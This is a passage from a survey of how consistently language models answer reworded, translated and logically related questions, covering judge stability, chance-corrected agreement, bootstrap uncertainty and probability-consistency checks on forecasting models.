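Much of the difference between coherence and the other tasks comes from the rating scale, because a judge with five labels has more ways to change its answer than a judge with two. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the average gap for coherence shrank from −0.181 to −0.074. Scores on two-label tasks can also miss changes, since a judge can become much less sure of a "yes" without changing the score.

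Missing answers can also make a score hard to interpret. On the relevance task, which used passages from a collection about COVID-19, claude-sonnet refused 24.7% of the requests, and 22.4% of its remaining replies were unreadable. Bellibatlu and colleagues left out the refusals and counted unreadable replies as disagreements. The judge's rewording agreement could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on how it would have answered the refused requests.

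Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Nobody independently checked that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs call for the same judgement, although a program checked that they use the same labels and don't reverse the question. All the prompts are in English, and none of the 25 judges is an OpenAI model. The researchers set the 0.02 threshold after the first judge's results were in, and the 0.90 floor after a pilot run. Each item appears with only one pair of instructions, so the results can't show which instruction is the most stable.

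Two flaws in an earlier version of the benchmark produced misleading scores. The two comparison tasks always put the correct option first, so a judge that always chose the first option looked perfectly consistent and perfectly accurate. One instruction also asked whether a response contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "yes" and made every judge look inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark.

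### Correcting for agreement by chance

A judge that answers "yes" to almost everything will agree with itself under any wording. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of all items that get label $k$ under the first and second wordings. Suppose two judges each have a rewording agreement of 0.90. The first answers "yes" to half the items under both wordings, so its chance agreement is 0.50 and its kappa is 0.80. The second answers "yes" to 90% of the items under both wordings, so its chance agreement is 0.82 and its kappa is 0.44.

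If a judge always gives the same label, chance agreement is 1 and the formula for kappa becomes 0/0. Kappa calculated separately for each ParaRel relation would therefore be undefined for the baseline that ignores the subject of the question, even though that baseline had a raw consistency of 100%. The correction matters most when there are only a few labels. For free-text questions with thousands of possible answers, chance agreement is usually close to zero, so kappa is almost the same as raw agreement.

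Kappa can also understate a judge's consistency. If 95% of the statements in a test are true, a good judge should answer "yes" to nearly all of them, and a few changed verdicts will sharply reduce its kappa. Reporting both kappa and raw agreement is better, as Bellibatlu and colleagues do. They also checked how often each judge used each label, and found that none came close to giving the same label every time.

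A weighted kappa gives partial credit to ratings that are close but not equal. For coherence, gemma-4-31b gave the same rating under both wordings for 84.8% of the summaries, and its weighted kappa was 0.941. Most of its changes were therefore probably small, such as from 3 to 4.

### How precise a score is

A consistency score comes from a sample of questions, so another sample would give a somewhat different score. Treating every pair of answers as separate evidence underestimates this uncertainty, because one answer appears in several pairs. In the worked example, a single B answer causes all four disagreements.

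With 100 questions and five wordings each, there are 1,000 pairs. If these were independent, a score of 0.60 would have a margin of error of about 3 points. But if the scores of individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible when a model answers some questions consistently and others not, the margin is about 7 points. A difference of 5 points between two models might then be due to chance.

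The usual solution is to resample whole questions, a method called the cluster bootstrap. A program draws questions at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original test. It keeps all the answers to each question together and recalculates the score. It repeats this many times (2,000 in *JudgeSense*), and the middle 95% of the scores forms an interval. For coherence, the interval runs from −0.258 to −0.154 for claude-haiku and from −0.116 to 0.008 for deepseek-v4-flash.

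A small gap with a wide interval is weak evidence of stability. The gap for deepseek-v4-flash was −0.020 when it judged whether statements were true, but the interval implies that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.05 or more. Of the 87 combinations that met the 0.90 floor, 36 had gaps too small for the test to detect reliably.

Questions can also be related to each other. The 250 summaries in the coherence task came from 92 articles, and the 250 relevance items came from 50 topics. When Bellibatlu and colleagues resampled whole articles and topics, the average gap on all four tasks was still clearly larger than 0.02.

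That calculation accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models. The 25 judges came from eight companies, and seven of the judges came from Alibaba. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so if those seven respond to a rewording in the same way, they aren't seven independent pieces of evidence. When Bellibatlu and colleagues recalculated the uncertainty with the models grouped by company, the standard errors rose by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. All four tasks had passed the 0.02 threshold when each model counted separately, but only coherence and truth passed it after the grouping.

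Grouping judges by company may not fully account for their shared errors. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that nine judges from seven model families made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. In an earlier version of their paper, Bellibatlu and colleagues used three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the choice of task affected stability more than the choice of judge. They withdrew that claim after finding that the two mattered about equally with 25 judges.

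## How much models' answers change when a question is reworded

Researchers disagree about how much rewording affects language models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring methods caused much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. Faghih and colleagues found that models often switch between right and wrong answers even when their average accuracy hardly changes. Both claims can be true, because Hua and colleagues mostly compared averages over whole benchmarks, while Faghih and colleagues followed individual questions.

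### How scoring can exaggerate the effect

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks, three with multiple-choice questions and three with free-text answers. Each question appeared unchanged in 12 templates with different instructions. The multiple-choice templates also varied the labels on the options and the form of the reply. In one, the model had to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", while another numbered the options and ended with "Response:".

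Earlier studies often scored multiple-choice questions without letting the model write a reply. They counted whichever permitted option the model gave the highest probability as the next piece of text. This can go wrong if the template leads the model to begin its reply with other words, such as "I have chosen". Hua and colleagues compared this method with using a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which read each written reply and decided whether it matched the reference answer.

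Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, depended heavily on the method. Under the probability method, its accuracy varied by template from 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge model, the standard deviation was 0.005 and the average accuracy was about 90%.

Hua and colleagues also checked whether the models' ranking stayed the same across templates. They calculated the rank correlation between each pair of templates and averaged the results. A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. In the table, "older scoring" means option probabilities for the first three benchmarks and rule-based matching for NarrativeQA and MATH.

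| Benchmark | Older scoring | Judge model, same models | Judge model, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

The fairest comparison of the two methods uses the same models for both. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the judge model raised the correlation among the four open models only to 0.50. The 0.90 figure includes three commercial models that are probably much stronger, so they would rank above the open ones under almost any template. Small changes in rank also affect the correlation less when there are more models. If two models with adjacent ranks swap places, it falls from 1 to 0.80 with four models, but only to 0.96 with seven.

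On MATH, rule-based scoring was as stable as scoring by a judge model because the program could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions. The problem is therefore poor matching, and a judge model is only one way to fix it. The judge model also improved stability for older models. For Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, it cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02.

### Changes that averages hide

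Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves and tested 13 models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5 7B and six sizes of Qwen-3. Like Hua and colleagues, they found that average accuracy was fairly stable. Rewording usually changed it by no more than about 5 points, and never by more than 7.3.

Individual questions were much less stable. In the worst cases, most wordings led to a different label than the original did on 23% of questions, and 47% of question sets contained conflicting labels. The labels were "correct" and "incorrect", plus "not attempted" for factual questions. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 in percent.

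| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 38.3 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Average accuracy over the wordings | 37.4 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Accuracy by majority | 38.4 | 75.1 | 93.6 | 90.9 |
| Original and majority labels differ | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Wordings get at least two different labels | 29.7 | 21.0 | 15.1 | 7.7 |
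| Correct under every wording | 25.0 | 58.5 | 70.0 | 84.6 |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy was almost the same whether it was scored on the original wording or by majority across wordings, but the two methods gave different labels for about one question in seven. Of the questions it answered correctly in the original wording, it failed to answer about a third correctly in at least one other wording.

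Rigid scoring is unlikely to explain these changes. Four judge models graded the factual answers, and Faghih and colleagues accepted a label only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI judges. For mathematics, their program treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same.

But some of the changes are only between a wrong answer and no answer. GPT-3.5 declined to answer 54% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording and an average of 65% across the wordings. A model that nearly always declines can also look very stable. For Qwen-2.5 7B, the original label differed from the majority label on only 1.8% of SimpleQA questions, but the model declined to answer 97% of them.

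The mathematics figures are also inconsistent with each other, so the amount of conflict on mathematics questions is uncertain. If GPT-4.1 was correct on 94.0% of GSM8K questions at first and on 70.0% under every wording, at least 24.0% of the questions had conflicting labels, but the paper reports 15.1%. The MATH-500 figures imply at least 9.8%, compared with a reported 7.7%. For Qwen-3 0.6B, the model behind the 47% figure, a more detailed breakdown implies about 65%.

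Faulty rewordings may also have affected the GSM8K results. All 13 models were 3.3 to 6.4 points less accurate on average across the wordings than on the original. The annotators had disagreed with the automatic filters on 7.6% of the GSM8K rewordings they checked, which is enough to explain much of this drop. The models could also have seen the original questions in training, but Faghih and colleagues point out that memorisation can't explain the many improvements. For example, GPT-4.1's majority label was correct for 22% of the GSM8K questions that it got wrong in their original wording.

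### Where the findings agree

Hua and colleagues' own data show the same kind of instability. Three students judged one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions kept the same grade under all 12. The share was 88% on SimpleQA but 52% on GPQA Diamond, where the students judged Gemma-2's answers.

Hua and colleagues regard 73% as high and conclude that templates have little effect on correctness. This is reasonable for a single change of template, because 73% of questions would keep the same grade under all 12 templates if each template had an independent 97.4% chance of producing the usual grade. In practice, the changes are probably concentrated in questions that are difficult for the model, so the average probably understates the effect of templates on those questions.

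Both studies tested GPT-4.1-mini, so their results can be roughly compared. On SimpleQA, the model's grade changed on 12% of Hua and colleagues' questions and 18% of Faghih and colleagues'. The extra "not attempted" label may explain some of that difference. On competition mathematics, the grade changed on 32% of Hua and colleagues' questions. Faghih and colleagues report 7.5%, although their accuracy figures imply at least 11%. Hua and colleagues therefore found more instability on mathematics, even though they are more optimistic about how models handle rewording. However, their mathematics templates also contained different worked examples, so the wording was not the only thing that changed. Their 32% also comes from 50 questions, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points.

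The data therefore conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A stable average may be enough for someone choosing between models, if the scoring is sound. But a user with one question needs to know whether the answer to that question would change if it were reworded, which the average doesn't measure.

It is unclear how much of the instability is due to chance. Both teams used greedy decoding, and Faghih and colleagues attribute the remaining changes to the models' sensitivity to wording. But greedy decoding doesn't remove numerical noise from batching and hardware, and neither team adjusted its results for how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. GPT-4.1 had the most conflicting labels on SimpleQA, where answers are usually short and noise has few tokens to affect. This suggests that noise isn't the main cause, but the evidence is weak because the model is also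 least accurate on SimpleQA, and so perhaps most often gives two answers similar probabilities there.

### Model size and reasoning

Faghih and colleagues compared six Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over the four benchmarks, larger models were more accurate and their labels changed less often. On GSM8K, the mismatch between original and majority labels fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest. The comparison can't show whether larger models are more stable for any reason other than making fewer mistakes.

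Writing a long chain of thought before answering made the same models more stable on average, but the benefit depended on the type of question. The table shows how often the original and majority labels differed, in percent.

| Parameters | SimpleQA, no reasoning | SimpleQA, reasoning | TruthfulQA, no reasoning | TruthfulQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 | 28.4 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
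| 1.7 billion | 21.8 | 13.7 | 23.1 | 17.7 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 | 18.8 | 19.0 | 10.9 |
| 8 billion | 16.3 | 20.2 | 15.7 | 8.0 |
| 14 billion | 16.3 | 19.2 | 11.7 | 9.9 |
| 32 billion | 15.0 | 20.5 | 13.7 | 9.5 |

Reasoning reduced the mismatch for every model on TruthfulQA but increased it for four of the six on SimpleQA. On the harder mathematics questions in MATH-500, reasoning raised the share that the largest model answered correctly under every wording from 76.7% to 93.6%. A chain of thought can help a model work through a calculation, but it can't supply an obscure fact that the model never learned. On SimpleQA, the largest model's accuracy stayed at about 4% with reasoning.

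Some of the increase on SimpleQA may reflect changes in when the models declined to answer. The smallest model declined 90% of the original questions without reasoning and 38% with it, so reasoning gave it many more chances to switch between a wrong answer and no answer. The 14-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 25% to 60%. The models also weren't scored on exactly the same questions with and without reasoning. The largest model's TruthfulQA results, for example, cover 388 questions without reasoning and 275 with it.

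Faghih and colleagues also asked seven models to reword each question themselves before answering it. Six then answered more SimpleQA questions correctly, but most also gave more wrong answers because they declined less often. Qwen-3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, and its wrong answers were almost unchanged.

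All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are much stronger, so the rates at which answers changed here may not apply to them.

### Medical questions

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine of which had extra medical training. The models answered 200 multiple-choice questions in their original wording and in the rewordings that had passed the checks on meaning. At least one rewording changed whether the model's answer was correct on 15% to 37% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set. On average, a single rewording changed the chosen option in 7% to 17% of cases.

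Medical training did not reliably make the models more stable. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical had the highest accuracy on MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing questions, at 72%. It was also the least stable, as rewording changed whether its answer was correct on 37% of questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B was the most stable, at 15%, but it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. Much of its stability probably came from being wrong under every wording, since 29% is not far above guessing with five options per question.

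Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday language tended to change the most answers, while expanding abbreviations or switching to the passive voice changed fewer. The effect of everyday language is especially relevant to patients, who are less likely than doctors to use clinical terms.

Alkaeed and colleagues took each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, a kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. The objection is weaker here because the instructions, the options and the final cue "Answer:" stayed the same in every version. Still, these answers may differ from the ones the models would have written in a full reply.

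Most of the results also come from compressed versions of the models, which store their parameters less precisely to save memory. On one question set, rewording changed whether Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on 20% of questions in the compressed version and 12% in the full version, but compression made some other models look slightly more stable. With about 100 questions in each set, small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

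### Open-ended requests

Requests such as "Write a metaphor about time" have no single correct answer, so researchers have to compare the replies with each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 reword each of 30 open-ended prompts four times. They collected 20 replies to every version from each of 42 models, at a temperature of 1, and measured the similarity of the replies with embeddings.

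Replies to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 for replies to different wordings of it. The first figure serves as repeat agreement, so rewording lowered similarity by an estimated 0.04. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models respond fairly consistently when a prompt is reworded. In their examples for the metaphor prompt, the replies to every wording compare time to a river.

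However, two replies can have a similarity of 0.781 and still express different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used the same embedding model to compare replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the replies' shared topic and format.

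This also means the difference of 0.04 matters more than it seems to. If replies with different ideas score about 0.71, they are only about 0.11 below the average for replies to an identical prompt, and rewording the prompt removes roughly a third of that gap. The estimate is crude because it combines medians with averages and the studies used different models.

Labeling the idea in each reply would be more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, using Claude Fable 5 to identify what each metaphor compared time to. About 80% of the replies mentioned a river. They didn't examine how common each comparison was across rewordings, but the same method could show whether rewording a request changes the idea or only how the model expresses it.

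### Questions in different languages

Translation is an extreme form of rewording because it changes every word while keeping most of the meaning. In an early test, *Separating form and meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether pairs of sentences were paraphrases or whether one entailed the other. The model then translated the instructions and sentences between English and German or Chinese, and answered again. The two answers matched in 63% to 86% of cases.

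Bad translation could explain some of the mismatches, so Ohmer and colleagues also tried translating only the instructions. Native speakers had checked these translations and found only small deviations. The answers still changed in 7% to 31% of cases, which suggests that the model's understanding of the task depended partly on the language. Some of the changes may have been due to chance, because the answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.25.

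In *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi and colleagues (2023) found that models' answers to factual questions had low consistency across languages on average, and that model size had no visible effect. Consistency was higher between languages that shared more vocabulary. They measured it with RankC, which compares how a model ranks a list of possible answers in two languages, so a score is not the share of questions that get the same answer. As *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) defines RankC, agreement on the top answer carries the most weight, about 63% when the list is long. A model that only swaps its top two answers between languages therefore scores about 0.37.

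Some newer models do much better. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models answered yes or no to Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions and a Claude model did so on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral. GPT-5.4 is newer than any model that Hua, Faghih or Alkaeed and their colleagues tested for rewording, but stronger models have come out since.

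The percentages are consistent with a set of 48 questions, so each question accounts for about two percentage points. They exclude refusals, which matters most for Mistral because it refused 42% of the questions in Romansh. It voted yes on 17% of the questions in German and on 82% of those it answered in Romansh.

The agreement expected by chance also varies widely between the models. Grok had a consistency of 83.3%, but it voted no on at least 83% of the questions in every language. If its votes in the four languages were unrelated, all four would still match on about 61% of the questions. GPT-5.4 voted yes on nearly half of the questions, so its votes would all match by chance on about 13%. Its consistency of 97.9% is therefore much stronger evidence than Grok's 83.3% that the model responded to the content of the questions.

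Models can still answer differently across languages after training aimed at consistency. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) reports that such training greatly improved agreement on reasoning problems, both among repeated answers in one language and between languages. Agreement within a language was still higher than agreement between languages, so random sampling didn't cause all of the remaining differences between languages.

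When questions have correct answers, a model may become more consistent between languages simply because it answers more of them correctly. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) proposes a way to separate gains in consistency from gains in accuracy when comparing methods. It sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is correct, then tests whether a method still improves consistency after accounting for these differences. The Swiss ballot questions avoid this problem because political choices have no correct answer.

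A translated question may also not have the same correct answer as the original. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) observes that researchers testing models on medical questions often translate one set of reference answers and count any difference between languages as an error, without showing that the same answer is right everywhere. One group of researchers used Spanish doctors' answers for every language and consulted no doctors from other countries. A drug's effect on the body doesn't depend on the language of the question, but advice about which drug to ask for may depend on the country where the patient lives. The language doesn't reliably identify that country, since a Spanish speaker could be in Madrid, Mexico City or Miami.

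## Testing answers to logically related questions

A rewording test compares answers to the same question, but answers to different questions can also conflict. Suppose a model answers that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, the Rhine is longer than the Thames, and the Thames is longer than the Danube. Without looking up the rivers' lengths, a tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong, but not which. Logical checks are therefore most useful when there is no answer key, as with forecasts.

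### Five constraints

Each constraint has one form for true-or-false answers and another for probabilities.

| Constraint | True or false | Probabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Exactly one of A and not-A is true | P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | If rain has a probability of 0.7, no rain has 0.3 |
| Entailment | If A entails B and A is true, B is true | P(A) ≤ P(B) | A team can't be likelier to win a tournament than to reach the final |
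| Symmetry | Swapping the two items doesn't change the answer | Both orders get the same probability | Norway borders Sweden if Sweden borders Norway |
| Transitivity | If A > B and B > C, then A > C | P(A > C) ≥ P(A > B) + P(B > C) − 1 | If the first two river comparisons get 0.9 and 0.8, the Danube must get at least 0.7 against the Thames |
| Conjunction | "A and B" is true only if both are | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | If rain gets 0.7 and wind gets 0.6, both together must get between 0.3 and 0.6 |

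If A entails B and A is false, B can be true or false, so a model that predicts a team will not win the tournament can consistently predict either that the team reaches the final or that it doesn't.

### From a sure loss to a score

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to a statement and 0.55 to its negation. Each probability can serve as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the corresponding statement is true. Someone who bought both bets would pay 1.15. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the buyer receives 1 and loses 0.15 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. If the two prices added up to 0.85, the seller would lose 0.15 instead.

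The simplest score is the size of the loss. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this score for negation in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* and called a violation "strong" if the loss exceeded 0.2.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, point out that this treats some very different errors alike. The pairs 0.50 and 0.60, and 0.89 and 0.01, both miss a total of 1 by 0.10. But a model that gives an event 0.89 should give its negation 0.11, which is eleven times 0.01. They instead imagine a trader who corrects the model's prices and earns the change in the logarithm of the price of whatever turns out to be true. The score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For an event with probability $p$ and a negation with probability $q$, it is:

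$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

For 0.60 and 0.55, the trader earns the most by moving the prices to about 0.526 and 0.474. The profit is 0.023 whether or not the event happens, and this is the pair's score. The pair 0.50 and 0.60 scores 0.010, and the pair 0.89 and 0.01 scores 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, so 0.60 and 0.55 fail. The profit is in the same unit for every constraint, so a tester can also add up the scores from different kinds of checks.

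### Early tests with fixed labels

In 2022, Jang and colleagues trained 14 models on standard language tasks and tested them on altered versions of the questions. The results depended heavily on the task. When the task was to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, BERT-large failed to change its answer on 90.8% of the pairs in which one sentence had been changed to mean the opposite. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, it failed on only 11.7%.

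About 68% of the SNLI training examples with a negation in the second sentence had the label "contradiction", so a model could pass a logical check by learning to choose that label whenever it saw a word like "not". BERT-large's better result on SNLI therefore probably doesn't mean that it understood negation.

Transitivity results varied just as much. In one task, models judged whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. If the meaning is the same in sentences 1 and 2, and in 2 and 3, it must be the same in 1 and 3. Even when BERT-large got the first two comparisons right, it got the third wrong 49.3% of the time, which is about what guessing would produce.

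Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023) ran many of the same tests on ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, using samples of 200 for the larger sets. On the word-meaning task, transitivity failures fell to 12.3% for ChatGPT and 3.6% for GPT-4. Symmetry didn't improve in the same way. Swapping the two sentences in the paraphrase task changed ChatGPT's answer in 13.0% of cases and GPT-4's in 11.0%, compared with 5.3% for Electra-large, an older and much smaller model trained on the task.

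These tests sometimes counted consistent answers as failures. In one example, two sentences describe police delivering a man's food order, which is "six pepperoni pizzas and two six-packs of soft drinks" in the first and "six pizzas and soda" in the second. The answer key labels the sentences equivalent, but a model might reasonably disagree because the second leaves out details. If the second sentence is changed so that the police don't deliver the food, the model should still answer "not equivalent", but the original score counts the unchanged answer as a failure.

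Jang and Lukasiewicz therefore added a score that includes only pairs for which the model's first answer was correct. This lowered ChatGPT's measured negation failure rate on the paraphrase task from 26.0% to 7.0%, but the score requires an answer key. A tester without one could include only the pairs that the model first labeled equivalent, because its second answer has to change only for those pairs.

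### Forecasts and other questions without an answer key

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, which they expanded into 1,220 variants. They asked each question several times and used the median answer. The table shows each model's rate of strong violations.

| Check | Example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will women hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035, or half or fewer? | 52.6% | 10.9% |
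| Rewording | The same question in four wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | The number of people who have climbed Everest can't fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The figures for Bayes' rule are not comparable with the others because Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation. A difference of 0.04 was enough to reach the 0.2 threshold, so GPT-4's 58.8% doesn't mean that it was five times worse at Bayes' rule than at negation.

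Chance explained only a small part of the rewording failures. Variation between answers to the identical question, sent four times, accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

The same approach works for decisions. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but then granted it when they made the suspect's record worse. People may disagree about who should get bail, but few would accept an additional crime as a reason to grant it.

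Paleka and colleagues examined whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. They tested eight models, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, on ten kinds of constraint. Most of the models answered 5,000 groups of related questions. The researchers compared each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (counted as 1 or 0). A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters tended to make larger errors.

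| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction limits | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Entailment | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check in the first row did well on both sets, but the negation check was useless on the news questions. There were few forecasters, so the highest correlations may be partly due to chance. Stronger models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined consistency score predicted Brier scores only slightly better than the exam did. A second measure, which compares each violation with the random error expected from a forecaster that simulates events,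 had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

These correlations also don't mean that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular constraints. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on those constraints, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other constraints or more accurate.

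The reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the rewording checks on questions from forecasting sites, and the two scores use equivalent formulas. A negated question always has different wording from the original, so most of the negation failures may come from general instability in the model's forecasts rather than a specific problem with negation.

### Tests on newer models

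The best recent models pass simple probability checks almost every time. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, a harder test. It uses a rule called the law of total probability, which makes an event's overall probability a weighted average of its probabilities under each possible cause. With only two possible causes, $A$ and $B$, the rule is:

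$$P(\text{event}) = P(A)\,P(\text{event given } A) + P(B)\,P(\text{event given } B)$$

Suppose a part comes from factory A with a probability of 0.3 and from factory B with a probability of 0.7. If 80% of A's parts and 10% of B's are faulty, the chance of a fault is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. A model is inconsistent if its answers agree with those figures but put the chance of a fault at 0.40. In Potash's test, the models had to infer the hidden cause, such as the factory, from records in the prompt.

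GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average discrepancies of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Near a probability of one half, that is about two and three percentage points. Longer reasoning didn't predict greater consistency. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

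Every question in this test had an exact answer, so Potash could check whether a model's inconsistent answers were also its inaccurate ones. Within each model, larger discrepancies tended to come with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. For someone with a single model, this result is more useful than a comparison between forecasters because it helps identify which answers to distrust. It is less certain whether the pattern also holds for real forecasts, where the evidence is rarely so complete.

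*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests forecasts about the stock market and also finds that more consistent models tend to be more accurate. It measures consistency by checking whether someone betting at the model's probabilities across a whole set of forecasts could be made to lose money whatever happens. This can reveal conflicts that checks on fewer forecasts miss. Suppose only one of three candidates can win, and a model gives each a probability of 0.40. Any two add up to 0.80, which is possible, but all three add up to 1.20, and the total can't exceed 1.

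Results can look much worse when researchers measure the probabilities of single words. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 families that had not been trained to follow instructions. One check was whether a model that accepts "dog" as a completion of "A Golden Retriever is a ___" also accepts "mammal".

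Some constraints are easy to satisfy by chance. Two statements can be true or false in four combinations, and "if A, then B" rules out only one of them, so random answers satisfy it 75% of the time. Richardson and colleagues therefore corrected for chance as Cohen's kappa does. A model that satisfies this constraint with a probability of 0.80 scores (0.80 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75), or 0.20. The smallest Gemma-3 model beat chance on 79.7% of the entailment examples, but the largest beat it on just 45.2%. No model beat chance on more than 23.1% of the negation examples.

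The larger models were more likely to favor the specific word, "dog", over the general one, "mammal". This makes sense as a prediction of what people write, since people rarely describe a Golden Retriever as a mammal. Richardson and colleagues adjusted the probabilities to allow for competition between plausible words, but the adjustment may not fully remove its effect. They also warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

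### Facts learned in one direction

A model can correctly name someone's mother but fail to name that woman's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied this by training models on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". After training on facts with the description first, as in this example, GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts with the name first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time and never gave the right name. Adding several paraphrases of each fact to the training data didn't help if they kept the same order.

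Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a parent for 79% of them but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The reverse questions used only the 1,573 pairs that GPT-4 had already identified, so the gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%. However, GPT-4 may have declined some questions to protect people's privacy.

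More recent models do much better. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. In a multiple-choice version, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for four, so the models could often recognise an answer they failed to recall.

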